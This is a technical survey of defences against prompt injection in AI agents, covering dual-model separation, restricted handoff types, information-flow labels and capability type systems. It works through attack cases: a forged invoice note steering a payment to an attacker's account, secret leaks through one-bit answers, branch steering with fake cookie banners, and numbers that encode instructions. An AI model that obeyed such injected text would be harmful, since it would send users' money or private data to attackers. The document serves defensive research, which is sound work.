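The best large-scale evidence that Rust reduces vulnerabilities comes from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of close to 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code.

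The one memory-safety flaw found in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in the unsafe part of an image-reading library. Android's memory allocator places inaccessible regions around large buffers, which would have made the flaw impossible to exploit. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. If that code had as many vulnerabilities per line as C++, Google would have expected around 200 in it.

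The exact ratio is uncertain because the Rust figure is based on a single flaw, and researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if Android's Rust code contained a hundred times as many vulnerabilities as have been found, its density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure. Rust didn't slow Google's developers down. Their Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than their C++ changes, and they had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

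These results should carry over best to the parts of AI software that resemble Android's code, such as model-file readers and request handlers. They are weaker evidence for GPU kernels, where more of the code is unsafe or belongs to closed libraries. Google also trains its developers and reviews unsafe code closely, which a small open-source project may not be able to do.

Many flaws in AI software aren't memory errors. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for packages related to language models. The largest group involved injection, such as an attacker's text ending up in a system command, which Rust's memory rules don't prevent. But the categories overlap. The study gives the vLLM flaw as an example of unsafe loading of serialized data, although its immediate cause was an out-of-bounds write.

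Memory safety does not prevent prompt injection. Even if a developer rewrote the model server, every GPU kernel and the harness from the invoice example in safe Rust, the model would still read the attacker's note and could still output the call `send_payment("9902", 9500)`. The harness would run that call without a memory error and send the attacker the money.

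## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

The note in the invoice works because the model that reads the file also requests the payment. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed giving those jobs to separate models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment.

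Between the two models sits a controller, which is ordinary software. It runs the tool calls and stores the results. When a result contains untrusted text, the controller gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as `$VAR1`. The invoice task might then go like this:

```
privileged model requests                    controller stores
read_file("invoice.txt")                     $VAR1: the whole file
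ask_quarantined("Which account?", $VAR1)     $VAR2: an account number
ask_quarantined("What total?", $VAR1)        $VAR3: an amount
send_payment($VAR2, $VAR3)
```

The controller replaces each name with the stored value just before it runs a call, so the privileged model plans the whole payment without receiving any of the file's text.

Some attacks now fail completely. If the note told the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, or to pay three times, the agent would do neither, because the privileged model never reads the note. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the planner decides which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

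The attacker in the example can still get paid, because the quarantined model reads the note and may answer "9902" and "9500", which the controller then puts into the payment. Quietly replacing the account number also works as well as before. According to Dongol, who checked his proofs by computer, an injection can't add a call but can corrupt an answer that the plan later uses.

A corrupted answer can also leak secrets. In one of Dongol's cases, an agent gives the quarantined model its user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks for a reply based on both, and sends that reply to the attacker. An instruction in the email can make the model copy the notes into the reply. The quarantined model needs no tools for this, because the plan sends the reply.

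A safer invoice agent would take the account number from a place the attacker can't write to. *Trident* (2026) describes a similar case in which a caterer's invoice arrives by email. The quarantined model only picks which of three suppliers on file sent the bill, and ordinary software looks up the account number in that supplier's record. The amount appears only in the email, so the system caps it at $5,000. Under those rules, a payment to account 9902 or a payment of $9,500 would fail. The attacker could still inflate the printing firm's bill up to the cap, but the money would go to the firm.

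### When the file decides the plan

Handling text by name works as long as the user's request specifies what to do. Suppose the user had said "deal with whatever is in `invoice.txt`". The file might contain a new bill, a reminder about one already paid, or a question about an order, and each calls for a different action. A privileged model that sees only `$VAR1` can't choose between them. If the controller showed it the text, the model would also read the attacker's note.

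*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sorts the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, by whether the sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. The sequence does depend on it in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the tasks in the chat program Slack. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

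Willison's original proposal made one exception for such cases. The quarantined model may sort text into a fixed set of categories and pass on its answer, provided the controller checks that the answer is exactly one of those categories.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model four types of value: an integer, a decimal number, true or false, or one item from a list that the developer has vetted. It can combine several values into a "handoff", and any list in the handoff must be short. Most model providers offer a feature that forces a model's output to fit such a format. Free text stays in variables that the privileged model can't read, but the privileged model may send any information to the quarantined model.

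For the vaguer invoice request, the handoff could be one item from the list `bill`, `reminder`, `question`, `other`. The attacker's note may cause the wrong item to come back, but it can't get "send $9,500 to account 9902" to the privileged model, because that isn't on the list.

An integer of unlimited size could encode an instruction, although Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers are safe because an instruction needs free text. Computers store letters as numbers, and 806589 is the standard codes for P, A and Y in a row. A long enough integer could spell out a whole sentence. A model would have to decode the number and then obey it, which seems unlikely, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on that. The researchers limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of decoding attack, and limiting the size of each integer would prevent it for single numbers too.

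### Three agents with restricted types

Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the method. They consider the plain dual-model pattern too restrictive for all three, because the privileged model needs information from untrusted text to choose an action. They compared each design with an undefended agent but did not measure a plain dual-model version.

The shopping agent looks for a product on a simulated website and buys it. The undefended version reads customer reviews, and the attacker adds text to one review claiming that the product is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page. Hiding the reviews would stop this attack, but the agent would lose evidence about the product's quality. In the defended version, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median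 of each score and the number of reviews.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. It can read its user's calendar, and a malicious correspondent asks it for the full event descriptions. To negotiate, the agent needs the times the correspondent suggested, so the quarantined model turns the emails into a list of one-hour slots chosen from a fixed set. The privileged model compares these slots with the calendar. If it proposes other times, a separate model with no contact with the quarantined one writes the email.

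The third agent repairs software. Its input is a public bug report, to which the attacker adds a request to create an unrelated file. Without the report, the agent would have to guess what was wrong in a large body of code. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and returns a bug category, the likely size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places by file and line number. A planning model uses this handoff to write three repair plans in plain language. Another quarantined model, which has seen the report, picks the best plan but returns only the plan's number. The privileged model then makes the repair using the handoff and the chosen plan.

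| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, restricted types | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug repair | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues measured utility without attacks on 500 shopping requests, 100 simulated pairs of people and 180 real bug reports. They used GPT-4o for the first two agents and Claude Sonnet 4 for bug repair. Each case study used one fixed injection, so the attack success rates of zero mainly confirm that the code works as designed.

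The calendar result is the most convincing because a meeting time fits into a fixed list with almost nothing lost, and the attack on the undefended agent caused a serious leak. The shopping result is weaker evidence about utility. The simulated shop rewards a purchase that matches the requested attributes and price, and it originally had no reviews, so GPT-4o wrote them for the test. The test therefore can't show how much a real shopper would lose when two scores replace a review.

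Successful bug repairs fell by about 70%. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the missing explanation, since a line number shows the agent where to look but not what the program should have done.

### How much one answer can do

Restricted types still let an attacker influence the agent. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so the attacker may be able to choose between two outcomes. Ten such answers allow up to 1,024 combinations. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* ranks types by how much information they can carry, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but refuse a string of text.

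*Trident* turns the idea into a budget measured in bits. An answer with *k* possible values uses log₂ *k* bits. For the caterer's email, asking whether it contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three suppliers sent it uses about 1.58. Together, the two answers have six possible combinations. An attacker who can make a query or tool call fail can also use the failure as a signal, so each possible failure signal uses one bit from a separate budget.

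With an influence budget of β bits and a feedback budget of σ bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of actions. If both budgets are zero, the untrusted text can't change the sequence. The machine-checked proof holds the models' random choices and the user's approval decisions fixed. The bound doesn't cover the contents of sealed variables, so two runs with the same sequence of actions may send different messages.

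This bound limits how many things an attacker can make happen, but not how bad they are. For example, a bank's agent might approve a loan based on one bit, the quarantined model's answer to whether the applicant's documents show enough income. One bit can also leak a secret. Dongol gives a plan that sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on a quarantined model's answer. If that model has seen private notes, its answer can reveal a fact about them, although neither message contains any private text. Garby and colleagues, who use labels to let programmers build the separation themselves, object that nobody can tell from a single run whether a small value that got through was harmless or a leak.

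Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for one way of exploiting such answers. They study agents that use a screen and mouse, whose plans have to allow for many situations. A plan might include the step "if a cookie banner is visible, click it". An attacker can draw a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, so that the agent follows its original plan and clicks through to the attacker's website.

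*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these attacks succeed. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, a dual-model agent with branching plans. Separating the models made almost no difference against these attacks, which targeted this weakness. CaMeL-NOVA's designers had deliberately left out policies on what data its actions may use, so the result measures only the effect of the separation.

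Zingrillo and colleagues address this by attaching limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send, before the agent sees any web page. Their system blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's utility. But a language model writes the limits from the user's request and can get them wrong. In a check of 30 cases, 28 sets of limits were right, one blocked a legitimate action, and another allowed an unauthorised action.

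### Work that needs the words themselves

Many tasks involve free text that the acting model never has to understand. An agent can summarise an email, or forward the summary to a colleague, by passing a variable name instead of the text itself. The summary may still put its reader at risk. Willison imagines a summary that persuades the user to paste encoded private data into an attacker's website. He called his own design "pretty bad", partly because any later feature that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

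Bug repair is harder because the useful part of a bug report is often its explanation. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets an exploring agent send short hints to the agent that acts, but limits how much it can send. This preserved much of the original agent's utility on coding tasks and greatly reduced successful attacks. However, an attacker may still have shaped the hints, and the design has no formal guarantee.

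Putting text into a structured format doesn't solve this either, since a field that accepts any string can contain an instruction. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. With messages in JSON but no separation of tools, 14.18% still worked. Giving two agents separate tools reduced this to 0.31% without JSON and to zero with it. Because the test used only attacks that had beaten the single agent, the zero is weaker evidence of security against injections designed for the two-agent system.

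The more the user specifies, the more actions a system can rule out before it reads anything. "Finish the catering tasks in Jane's email" lets it rule out many, because the request at least fixes the sender and the subject. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks with varying degrees of freedom, *Trident* reports completing 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. Those runs used budgets too large to take effect, so the figures don't show how many tasks it would complete under a tight limit.

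A user who tells an agent to "do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions. If an attacker has added a line to the email, that line is part of what the email says, and no policy can always distinguish it from what the user wanted. The agent has to ask the user, who may have to ask Jane.

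## Labels that record where data came from

In the dual-model agent, the attacker's account number can still reach `send_payment`, because the controller fills in `$VAR2` without checking where its value came from. Information-flow control adds that check. Every value carries a label that records its source or secrecy, and the software around the model blocks any flow the policy forbids. Dorothy Denning published the underlying theory in 1976, and researchers applied it to operating systems and web applications long before they applied it to agents.

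### Labels and their order

The simplest labels use two scales. On the integrity scale, data is trusted or untrusted, and untrusted means that an attacker may have influenced it. On the confidentiality scale, data is public or secret. The symbol ⊑, read as "may flow to", gives the order on each scale:

```
trusted ⊑ untrusted
public  ⊑ secret
```

Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, and public data may go anywhere that accepts secret data. The reverse flows are forbidden.

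A new value takes the most restrictive of its inputs' labels on each scale, and the resulting label is called the join of the inputs' labels. For example, a summary that combines a trusted, secret sales report with an untrusted, public web page is untrusted and secret.

The same rule applies to a language model. Nobody can say for certain which parts of a conversation influenced a reply, so the reply's label is the join of all the labels in the conversation. After the model reads one untrusted web page, everything it writes in that conversation is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions a less strict approach, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from only those.

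Labels can also name people. If Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read another, then only Ben and Carla are allowed to read a summary of both. For integrity, a label can list everyone who might have written part of a value. When values are combined, the label on the result includes everyone listed on any of the original labels.

The software checks these labels just before it runs a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes two basic rules:

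- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The second rule stops the agent from sending a message to anyone who isn't allowed to read its contents. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, since an attacker could still make the agent send a message to a permitted reader. Some policies let a tool send data if the call satisfies either rule, so a secret can leave the system when the decision to send it was trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted it sent.

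### The invoice with labels

Suppose the payment tool requires a trusted account number. The dual-model agent's plan now carries these labels:

```
user's request                         trusted
$VAR1: contents of invoice.txt         untrusted
$VAR2: account number from $VAR1       untrusted
$VAR3: amount from $VAR1               untrusted
send_payment($VAR2, $VAR3)             blocked
```

This stops the attacker's note. It also stops an attack in which the file contains a false account number but no instruction, because any account number taken from the file is untrusted.

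Unfortunately, it also stops genuine invoices, because a label records where data came from, and genuine invoices come from the same folder as forged ones.

The agent can still pay the firm by looking up its account number in a supplier record, as in the caterer example. The number is labeled trusted only if the firm's name also comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the agent took the name from the invoice, the number would be labeled untrusted, because the attacker could have chosen which record the agent found.

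The payment amount needs its own rule. In the banking agent built by Garby and colleagues, the tool that sends money requires a trusted recipient but accepts an amount from any source, as long as the recipient is allowed to know it. So the attacker could still inflate the printing firm's bill. The agent's tool for scheduling payments does require a trusted amount.

### The branch not taken

Copying labels from inputs to results is not enough, because a program can reveal a secret through the choices it makes. This is called an implicit flow. J. S. Fenton described a classic example in 1974, and Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, give a short version. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

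```
public = true
temp = false
if secret: temp = true
if not temp: public = false
```

Suppose `secret` records whether a customer has more than $10,000 in the bank. The other two variables start with public labels. A simple tracker labels a variable secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

| | If `secret` is true | If `secret` is false |
|---|---|---|
| Third line | `temp` becomes true and its label becomes secret | The program skips the assignment, so `temp` stays false and public |
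| Fourth line | The program skips the assignment, so `public` stays true | `public` becomes false |
| Final value of `public` | True, with a public label | False, with a public label |

Either way, `public` ends up with the same value as `secret`, and the agent is allowed to email it to anyone. The tracker misses the leak because it only changes labels when an assignment runs. If `secret` is false, the third line does nothing, so `temp` keeps its public label, even though the lack of a change reveals information about `secret`.

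Buiras and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy. A tracker can analyse the program's text to find out what the skipped branch would have changed. It can stop the program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change a public variable. Or it can allow the change but stop the program if a later branch depends on that variable.

Under the second remedy, stopping the program still leaks information. Fenton's program halts on the third line if `secret` is true and finishes if it is false, so anyone who can see whether it finished learns the secret. Most information-flow systems accept this leak because one run usually reveals very little. The danger grows if an attacker can make the program run repeatedly. Garby and colleagues found that earlier trackers for agents had gaps of both kinds, including untracked retry loops that could leak a secret one bit at a time.

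### LIO's floating label

LIO, a Haskell library, handles implicit flows by giving the whole running program a single label. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, call this the current label. When the program reads a secret, the current label rises to secret. From then on, the program can't write to anything public.

LIO therefore stops Fenton's program whatever the secret is. Reading `secret` raises the current label before the program chooses a branch. LIO then blocks the assignment to `temp` if `secret` is true, or the assignment to `public` if it is false.

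This is simple but strict. Buiras and colleagues point out that a program that has read a secret can't write even an unrelated number, such as 42, to a public channel. LIO's `toLabeled` function can avoid this by running part of the program separately and returning the result in a sealed container with its own label. The main program can pass the container along, and its current label rises only if it opens the container.

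A sealed result works much like a variable in the dual-model pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reuses LIO for agents.

LIO also lets a programmer set a clearance, which is an upper limit on the current label. Stefan and colleagues illustrate this with a system for reviewing conference papers. A user named Clarice has a conflict of interest and must not see a certain review. LIO would stop her code from printing the review, but the code could read it and loop forever if the text matched her guess. Clarice could then learn whether she was right by seeing if the program finished. With a low enough clearance, her code can't read the review at all.

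### FIDES and selective hiding

An agent with one floating label would be unable to make payments as soon as it read an untrusted email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to delay this by hiding only the data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive.

Tools label the data they return, field by field if necessary. For an email, the sender's address might be trusted because the mail server has authenticated it, while the subject and body are untrusted. If the conversation is still trusted, the planning model receives the address but only variable names for the subject and body. In the original dual-model pattern, the planning model would receive none of the email.

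The planner can pass a variable containing a hidden value to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it directly. A value passed to a tool keeps its own label, so a policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. Direct inspection makes the whole conversation untrusted and restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle this in five steps:

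1. The agent reads the emails, and FIDES stores their untrusted text in a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers whether any email requests a meeting. Its answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The emails never reach the planner, but one untrusted bit does, so a policy that allows only fully trusted decisions would block the last step. The policy needs an exception for yes-or-no answers, which FIDES can identify if the label also records the answer's type.

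Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on too little information. In one test, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without inspecting any descriptions. FIDES allowed this because the decision used only trusted data.

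FIDES's designers prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, which means that a secret can't pass directly into public data along any given sequence of steps. This is weaker than preventing every implicit flow, because the choice between sequences may still depend on a secret. If an agent reads a private diagnosis and then calls one public service for diabetes and another for asthma, an observer can learn the diagnosis from the choice of service, even if neither call contains it. The designers argue that preventing this would be too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that might read secrets, it could hardly use any tool that might write public data. Their proof treats the language model as deterministic and doesn't cover signals such as timing.

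### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues set out to prove the stronger property. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents, with mathematical rules for how every program runs. Each value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model.

The dual-model pattern is not built into the language, but a programmer can create it from two operations. `fork` runs some code on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original. `clear` empties the current conversation. Together they make a quarantined model:

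```
quarantine(prompt) = fork( clear; ask(prompt) )
```

To get the account number from the invoice, the program passes `quarantine` a prompt that contains the file's text. `fork` copies the conversation, and `clear` empties the copy. The prompt then makes the copy untrusted, and the model's answer is also untrusted. `fork` then discards the copy, so the main conversation never contains the attacker's note and stays trusted.

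The model may also reply with code that the program can run. The code takes the label of the conversation that produced it, and everything it computes is at least as restricted. If the attacker's note makes the model write `send_payment("9902", 9500)`, the account number is untrusted even though it looks like an ordinary constant, and a payment tool that checks the label will reject the payment.

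LLMbda also blocks implicit flows through the conversation with the model. In one example, a program sends the model a message to remember that `x` is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it sends a second message to set `x` to true. If the program later queried the model for `x`, the answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because a branch that depends on a secret may not add to a public conversation.

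A third operation, `endorse`, marks untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an email into a category and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool requires a trusted subject, but the category comes from an untrusted email. The program checks that the category is on a short fixed list, as in Willison's exception, and then endorses it.

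`endorse` has no effect on secrecy, and it cannot remove distrust that comes from the code itself. If the model writes code in an untrusted conversation, anything that code endorses remains untrusted.

### Noninterference

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference. In its basic version, untrusted inputs can't influence trusted outputs, and secret inputs can't influence public outputs. More precisely, for any label *n*, if two inputs to a program agree on all data whose label may flow to *n*, then the two outputs also agree on all data whose label may flow to *n*.

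In the invoice example, *n* is "trusted", and the two runs use the honest file and the altered one. The inputs differ only in untrusted data, so every trusted output must be the same in both runs. If an account number in the output differs between the runs, it can't be labeled trusted, and the payment tool will reject it.

This definition needs two changes before it fits an agent. Two runs may differ by chance because a language model can answer the same prompt differently, so the definition has to compare the probabilities of the possible outputs. It also has to allow for runs that produce no result, either because the program loops forever or because a label check stops it.

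Suppose an agent's trusted output is either "approve" or "reject", with these probabilities:

| | Approve | Reject | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest file | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Altered file | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The definition allows the two rows to differ in this way because the unfinished runs could account for the whole difference. If all the unfinished runs on the honest file had ended in "reject", and all those on the altered file in "approve", both rows would show 50% "approve" and 50% "reject".

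Suppose the altered file led to "approve" 20% of the time and "reject" 70% of the time. The honest file already leads to "approve" in half of all runs. The rows could not match however the remaining runs ended, because each would need at least 50% for "approve" and 70% for "reject", which adds up to more than 100%. The altered file must have influenced the decision, so the program violates the definition.

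In general, let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of a visible outcome x for the two inputs. They are compatible if there is a function ω such that, for every x,

```
μ(x) ≤ ω(x)   and   ν(x) ≤ ω(x),
```

and the values of ω add up to at most 1. A program satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference if any two inputs that look the same to an observer lead to compatible probabilities. "Termination-insensitive" means that the observer may still learn something from whether the program finishes.

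If the program always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, half the sum of their differences can't exceed the average probability of getting no result. In the table, the differences are 10 and 20 percentage points, half their sum is 15, and the average probability of no result is also 15%. The guarantee is therefore weaker when label checks often interrupt the agent than when it nearly always finishes.

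### What the Lean proof covers

Garby and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The proof covers every program in the calculus, including agents that run code written by a model, and does not depend on the model behaving well.

Proving that two inputs lead to compatible probabilities requires a suitable ω. The proof uses a hypothetical second version of the program that skips any computation whose label rises above what the observer may see, and uses an empty value instead. This version behaves identically on both inputs because it skips everything that depends on their hidden differences. It is also at least as likely as the original to produce each visible outcome. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

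A second theorem covers programs that use `endorse`, which lets untrusted data influence trusted results. Secrets still can't influence public results in these programs, whatever untrusted input the attacker supplies.

The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and another theorem shows that it follows the rules used in the proof. This theorem assumes that each reply from the model is a fresh random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. A model provider that carried information from one conversation to another would break this assumption. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the provider over the network, so that code has to be trusted.

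The proof treats tools and their data as part of the program, so it doesn't cover what a real bank or mail server does. Developers must also label data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. If someone labels `read_file` as trusted, the agent will pay account 9902 even though the theorem still holds.

Models often make mistakes when they write code, but the ban on untracked retries limits how an agent can correct them, because an error message from a failed run may contain untrusted or secret data. The agent that Garby and colleagues built therefore first tests its plan on invented data, where every file has the same placeholder text and payments do nothing, and corrects any errors. It then writes a final plan and runs it once on the real data. This keeps real data out of the retries, but the agent can't repair the final plan if it fails.

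### What endorsement lets through

As the honest invoice shows, agents need endorsement because many legitimate tasks require them to act on something they have read, which strict labels forbid. This is why FIDES fails many of the banking tasks in which the user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse` from their agent, three of its 16 banking tasks became impossible.

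Their agent normally decides what to endorse when it writes its plan, before it reads any real data, so an injected note can't add an endorsement. But the plan may already contain one that helps the attacker. In the only attack that succeeded in their tests, the user had asked the agent to pay according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. The plan endorsed the file's contents, and in two runs the agent paid the attacker. Without `endorse`, the agent blocked the attack, but it also couldn't carry out the user's request when the file hadn't been tampered with.

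The planner treated a file as trustworthy even though an attacker could change it. Better tracking would not solve this, because the labels were correct and the program followed its rules. The calculus does not prevent a planner from endorsing everything. Developers can restrict endorsement to answers from a short list, as in the email example, but this works for account numbers only if the user already has a list of approved payees.

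Endorsement makes the risk easier to find, because a reviewer can search an LLMbda plan for `endorse` and see which untrusted values it accepts. In an ordinary agent, any text that enters the conversation can influence any later action.

### Asking the user

If the planner can't be relied on to decide what to trust, the agent can ask its user. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia on FIDES to ask users as rarely as possible. Too many requests cause what they call confirmation fatigue, in which users approve actions without reading them.

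FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may inspect a variable unnecessarily and then be blocked from using the tools it needs. Prudentia gives its planner the conversation's label and the policy for each tool. Before inspecting a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make next. It can then either ask the user to endorse the data, which keeps the conversation trusted, or inspect the data without endorsement and ask the user to approve each blocked call.

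Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten things to do, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one interruption instead of ten. But if the agent only needs to read the email and report back, asking for an endorsement would waste the user's time, so the planner can read it without one.

Prudentia has no similar blanket permission for secrets. Whether an agent should release private information depends on who will receive it and why, so the user has to approve each call that the policy blocks.

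Kolluri and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent could complete without interruption. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1%, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interruptions as FIDES across the tasks each completed (19.2 against 36.8), though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

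No real users took part in this test. The researchers counted the requests that an agent would have made and assumed that users would approve the legitimate ones and reject any that came from an attack. The figures show how often Prudentia would interrupt users, but not how well they would judge the requests.

Fewer interruptions may even make a mistake more harmful. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to the email, a user who endorses the whole email also approves that item. Approving each item separately would be more tedious, but the user would see the eleventh on its own. Prudentia's labels determine when a request appears, so an attacker can't suppress it, but might still influence the text that the user sees. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safe approval screen to future work.

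More detailed labels can reduce the number of approval requests. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a system for web-browsing agents in which an operator labels individual page elements. In tests with five models, the system blocked every attack and needed fewer approvals than earlier defences with the same guarantees. The operator still has to provide the labels, and the guarantees depend on those labels being correct.

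Prudentia could show the user the invoice file and ask for an endorsement. A careful user would probably notice an instruction to send $9,500 to a different account. If the attacker had replaced only the printing firm's account number, the file would look like an ordinary bill, and the user would have to check the number against an earlier invoice or call the firm.

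## Type systems that limit what an agent's program can do

LLMbda checks labels while an agent's program runs, so it may stop the program after three payments have already gone out. A compiler can check a whole program before any of it runs. To allow this, TACIT and ELBA, two systems from 2026, have the agent write a program instead of requesting tool calls one at a time. If the program's type includes an effect that the policy forbids, the compiler rejects the program, and the model can use the error to revise it.

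Writing a program also lets an agent use tools more flexibly than calling them one at a time. *Safe Scala*, a guide from VirtusLab, a software company that works with TACIT's designers, points out that a program can call the same tools in a loop and process the results itself. For example, an agent looking for the largest of 200 invoices can write a program that reads them all and returns one number. With single tool calls, all 200 files would enter the conversation. This flexibility is dangerous because a program in an ordinary language can usually run any command and contact any website.

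Most type systems only describe data, such as whether a value is a number or a string. Some also describe effects, such as running a system command. Zhou and colleagues, who built ELBA, give the example of a calculator on a public website, where a language model answers each question by writing a Haskell program. The harness accepts only programs of type `Int`, a whole number. Suppose a visitor asks the calculator to delete every file on the server and then work out the factorial of 5, and the model writes a program that does both. In Haskell, any step that runs a system command has a type marked `IO`, for input and output, and a program that includes such a step is marked `IO` too. The compiler therefore rejects the program. It would also reject a program that printed a friendly greeting, because the `IO` type doesn't distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones.

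### Capture sets

Haskell's `IO` mark shows that a program has some effect, but not which one. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a more detailed system for TACIT. Agents using TACIT write in Scala 3, whose experimental "capture checking" records which capabilities each function can reach. Suppose `f` is a capability for one file. A function that writes text to that file has this type:

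```
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function takes a string, returns nothing useful (`Unit`), and can access `f`. The list in braces is its capture set, which the compiler works out from the code. The set includes every capability the function uses and may include some it never uses. If the set is empty, the type is `String -> Unit` and the function is pure.

Scala's compiler still tracks a capability when it's stored inside another object. The language's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* gives the example of a logger that writes its messages to a file called `out`. The logger has the type `Logger^{out}`, so the compiler treats it as a capability too. A function that uses the logger isn't pure, even if its own code never mentions the file.

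### The Classified wrapper

TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper called `Classified`. The operator marks certain files or folders as classified, and agents receive the contents of those files only in sealed form. An agent's program can't open the wrapper, but it can pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method:

```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies the function to the contents and seals the result in a new wrapper. The arrow `->` means that the function must be pure. Take a program that has read a secret key and also has access to an ordinary file called `notes`:

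```
key.map(k => k.length)          accepted, gives a Classified[Int]
key.map(k => notes.write(k))    rejected
```

The second function has `notes` in its capture set, but `map` requires an empty set. The program therefore never runs, whether the model wrote that line by mistake or because an attacker told it to.

A sandbox would not stop this leak if the program had permission both to read the key and to write to `notes`.

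Fenton's implicit flow also fails in TACIT, because a program can branch on a sealed secret only inside `map`, which accepts only pure functions. Scala counts a mutable variable as a capability, so a function that sets an outside variable is not pure, and the compiler rejects it whatever the secret is.

### Access that expires

An agent's program gets access to files by requesting a folder and supplying a block of code that uses it:

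```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  access("README.md").read()
}
```

The capability for the folder works only inside the block. The compiler rejects a program that tries to keep the capability by returning a function that reads a file later, because that function's type would include the capability, which doesn't exist outside the block. Requests for commands and websites work the same way, with a list of permitted names in place of a folder.

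A path may depend on data that the compiler can't see, so TACIT's library checks each path at run time and raises an error if it lies outside the requested folder. `requestFileSystem` also requires its own capability, which prevents a program from calling it inside `map` to open a new folder and write a secret there.

### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala lets programmers bypass its type system. For example, a type cast can make the compiler treat a function as pure when it isn't. TACIT therefore relies on a restricted version of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists what this version forbids, including unchecked casts, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call code by name. Programs may use global library code only if it is written in safe mode or a developer has vouched for it.

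Developers need that second option because useful libraries have effects. A developer can mark a library `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents call it and makes the developer responsible for checking it. Agents can't use the mark in their own programs. One example from Scala is an email function that shows each message to the user and sends it only after the user agrees. The agent can call this function but not the ordinary mail library underneath.

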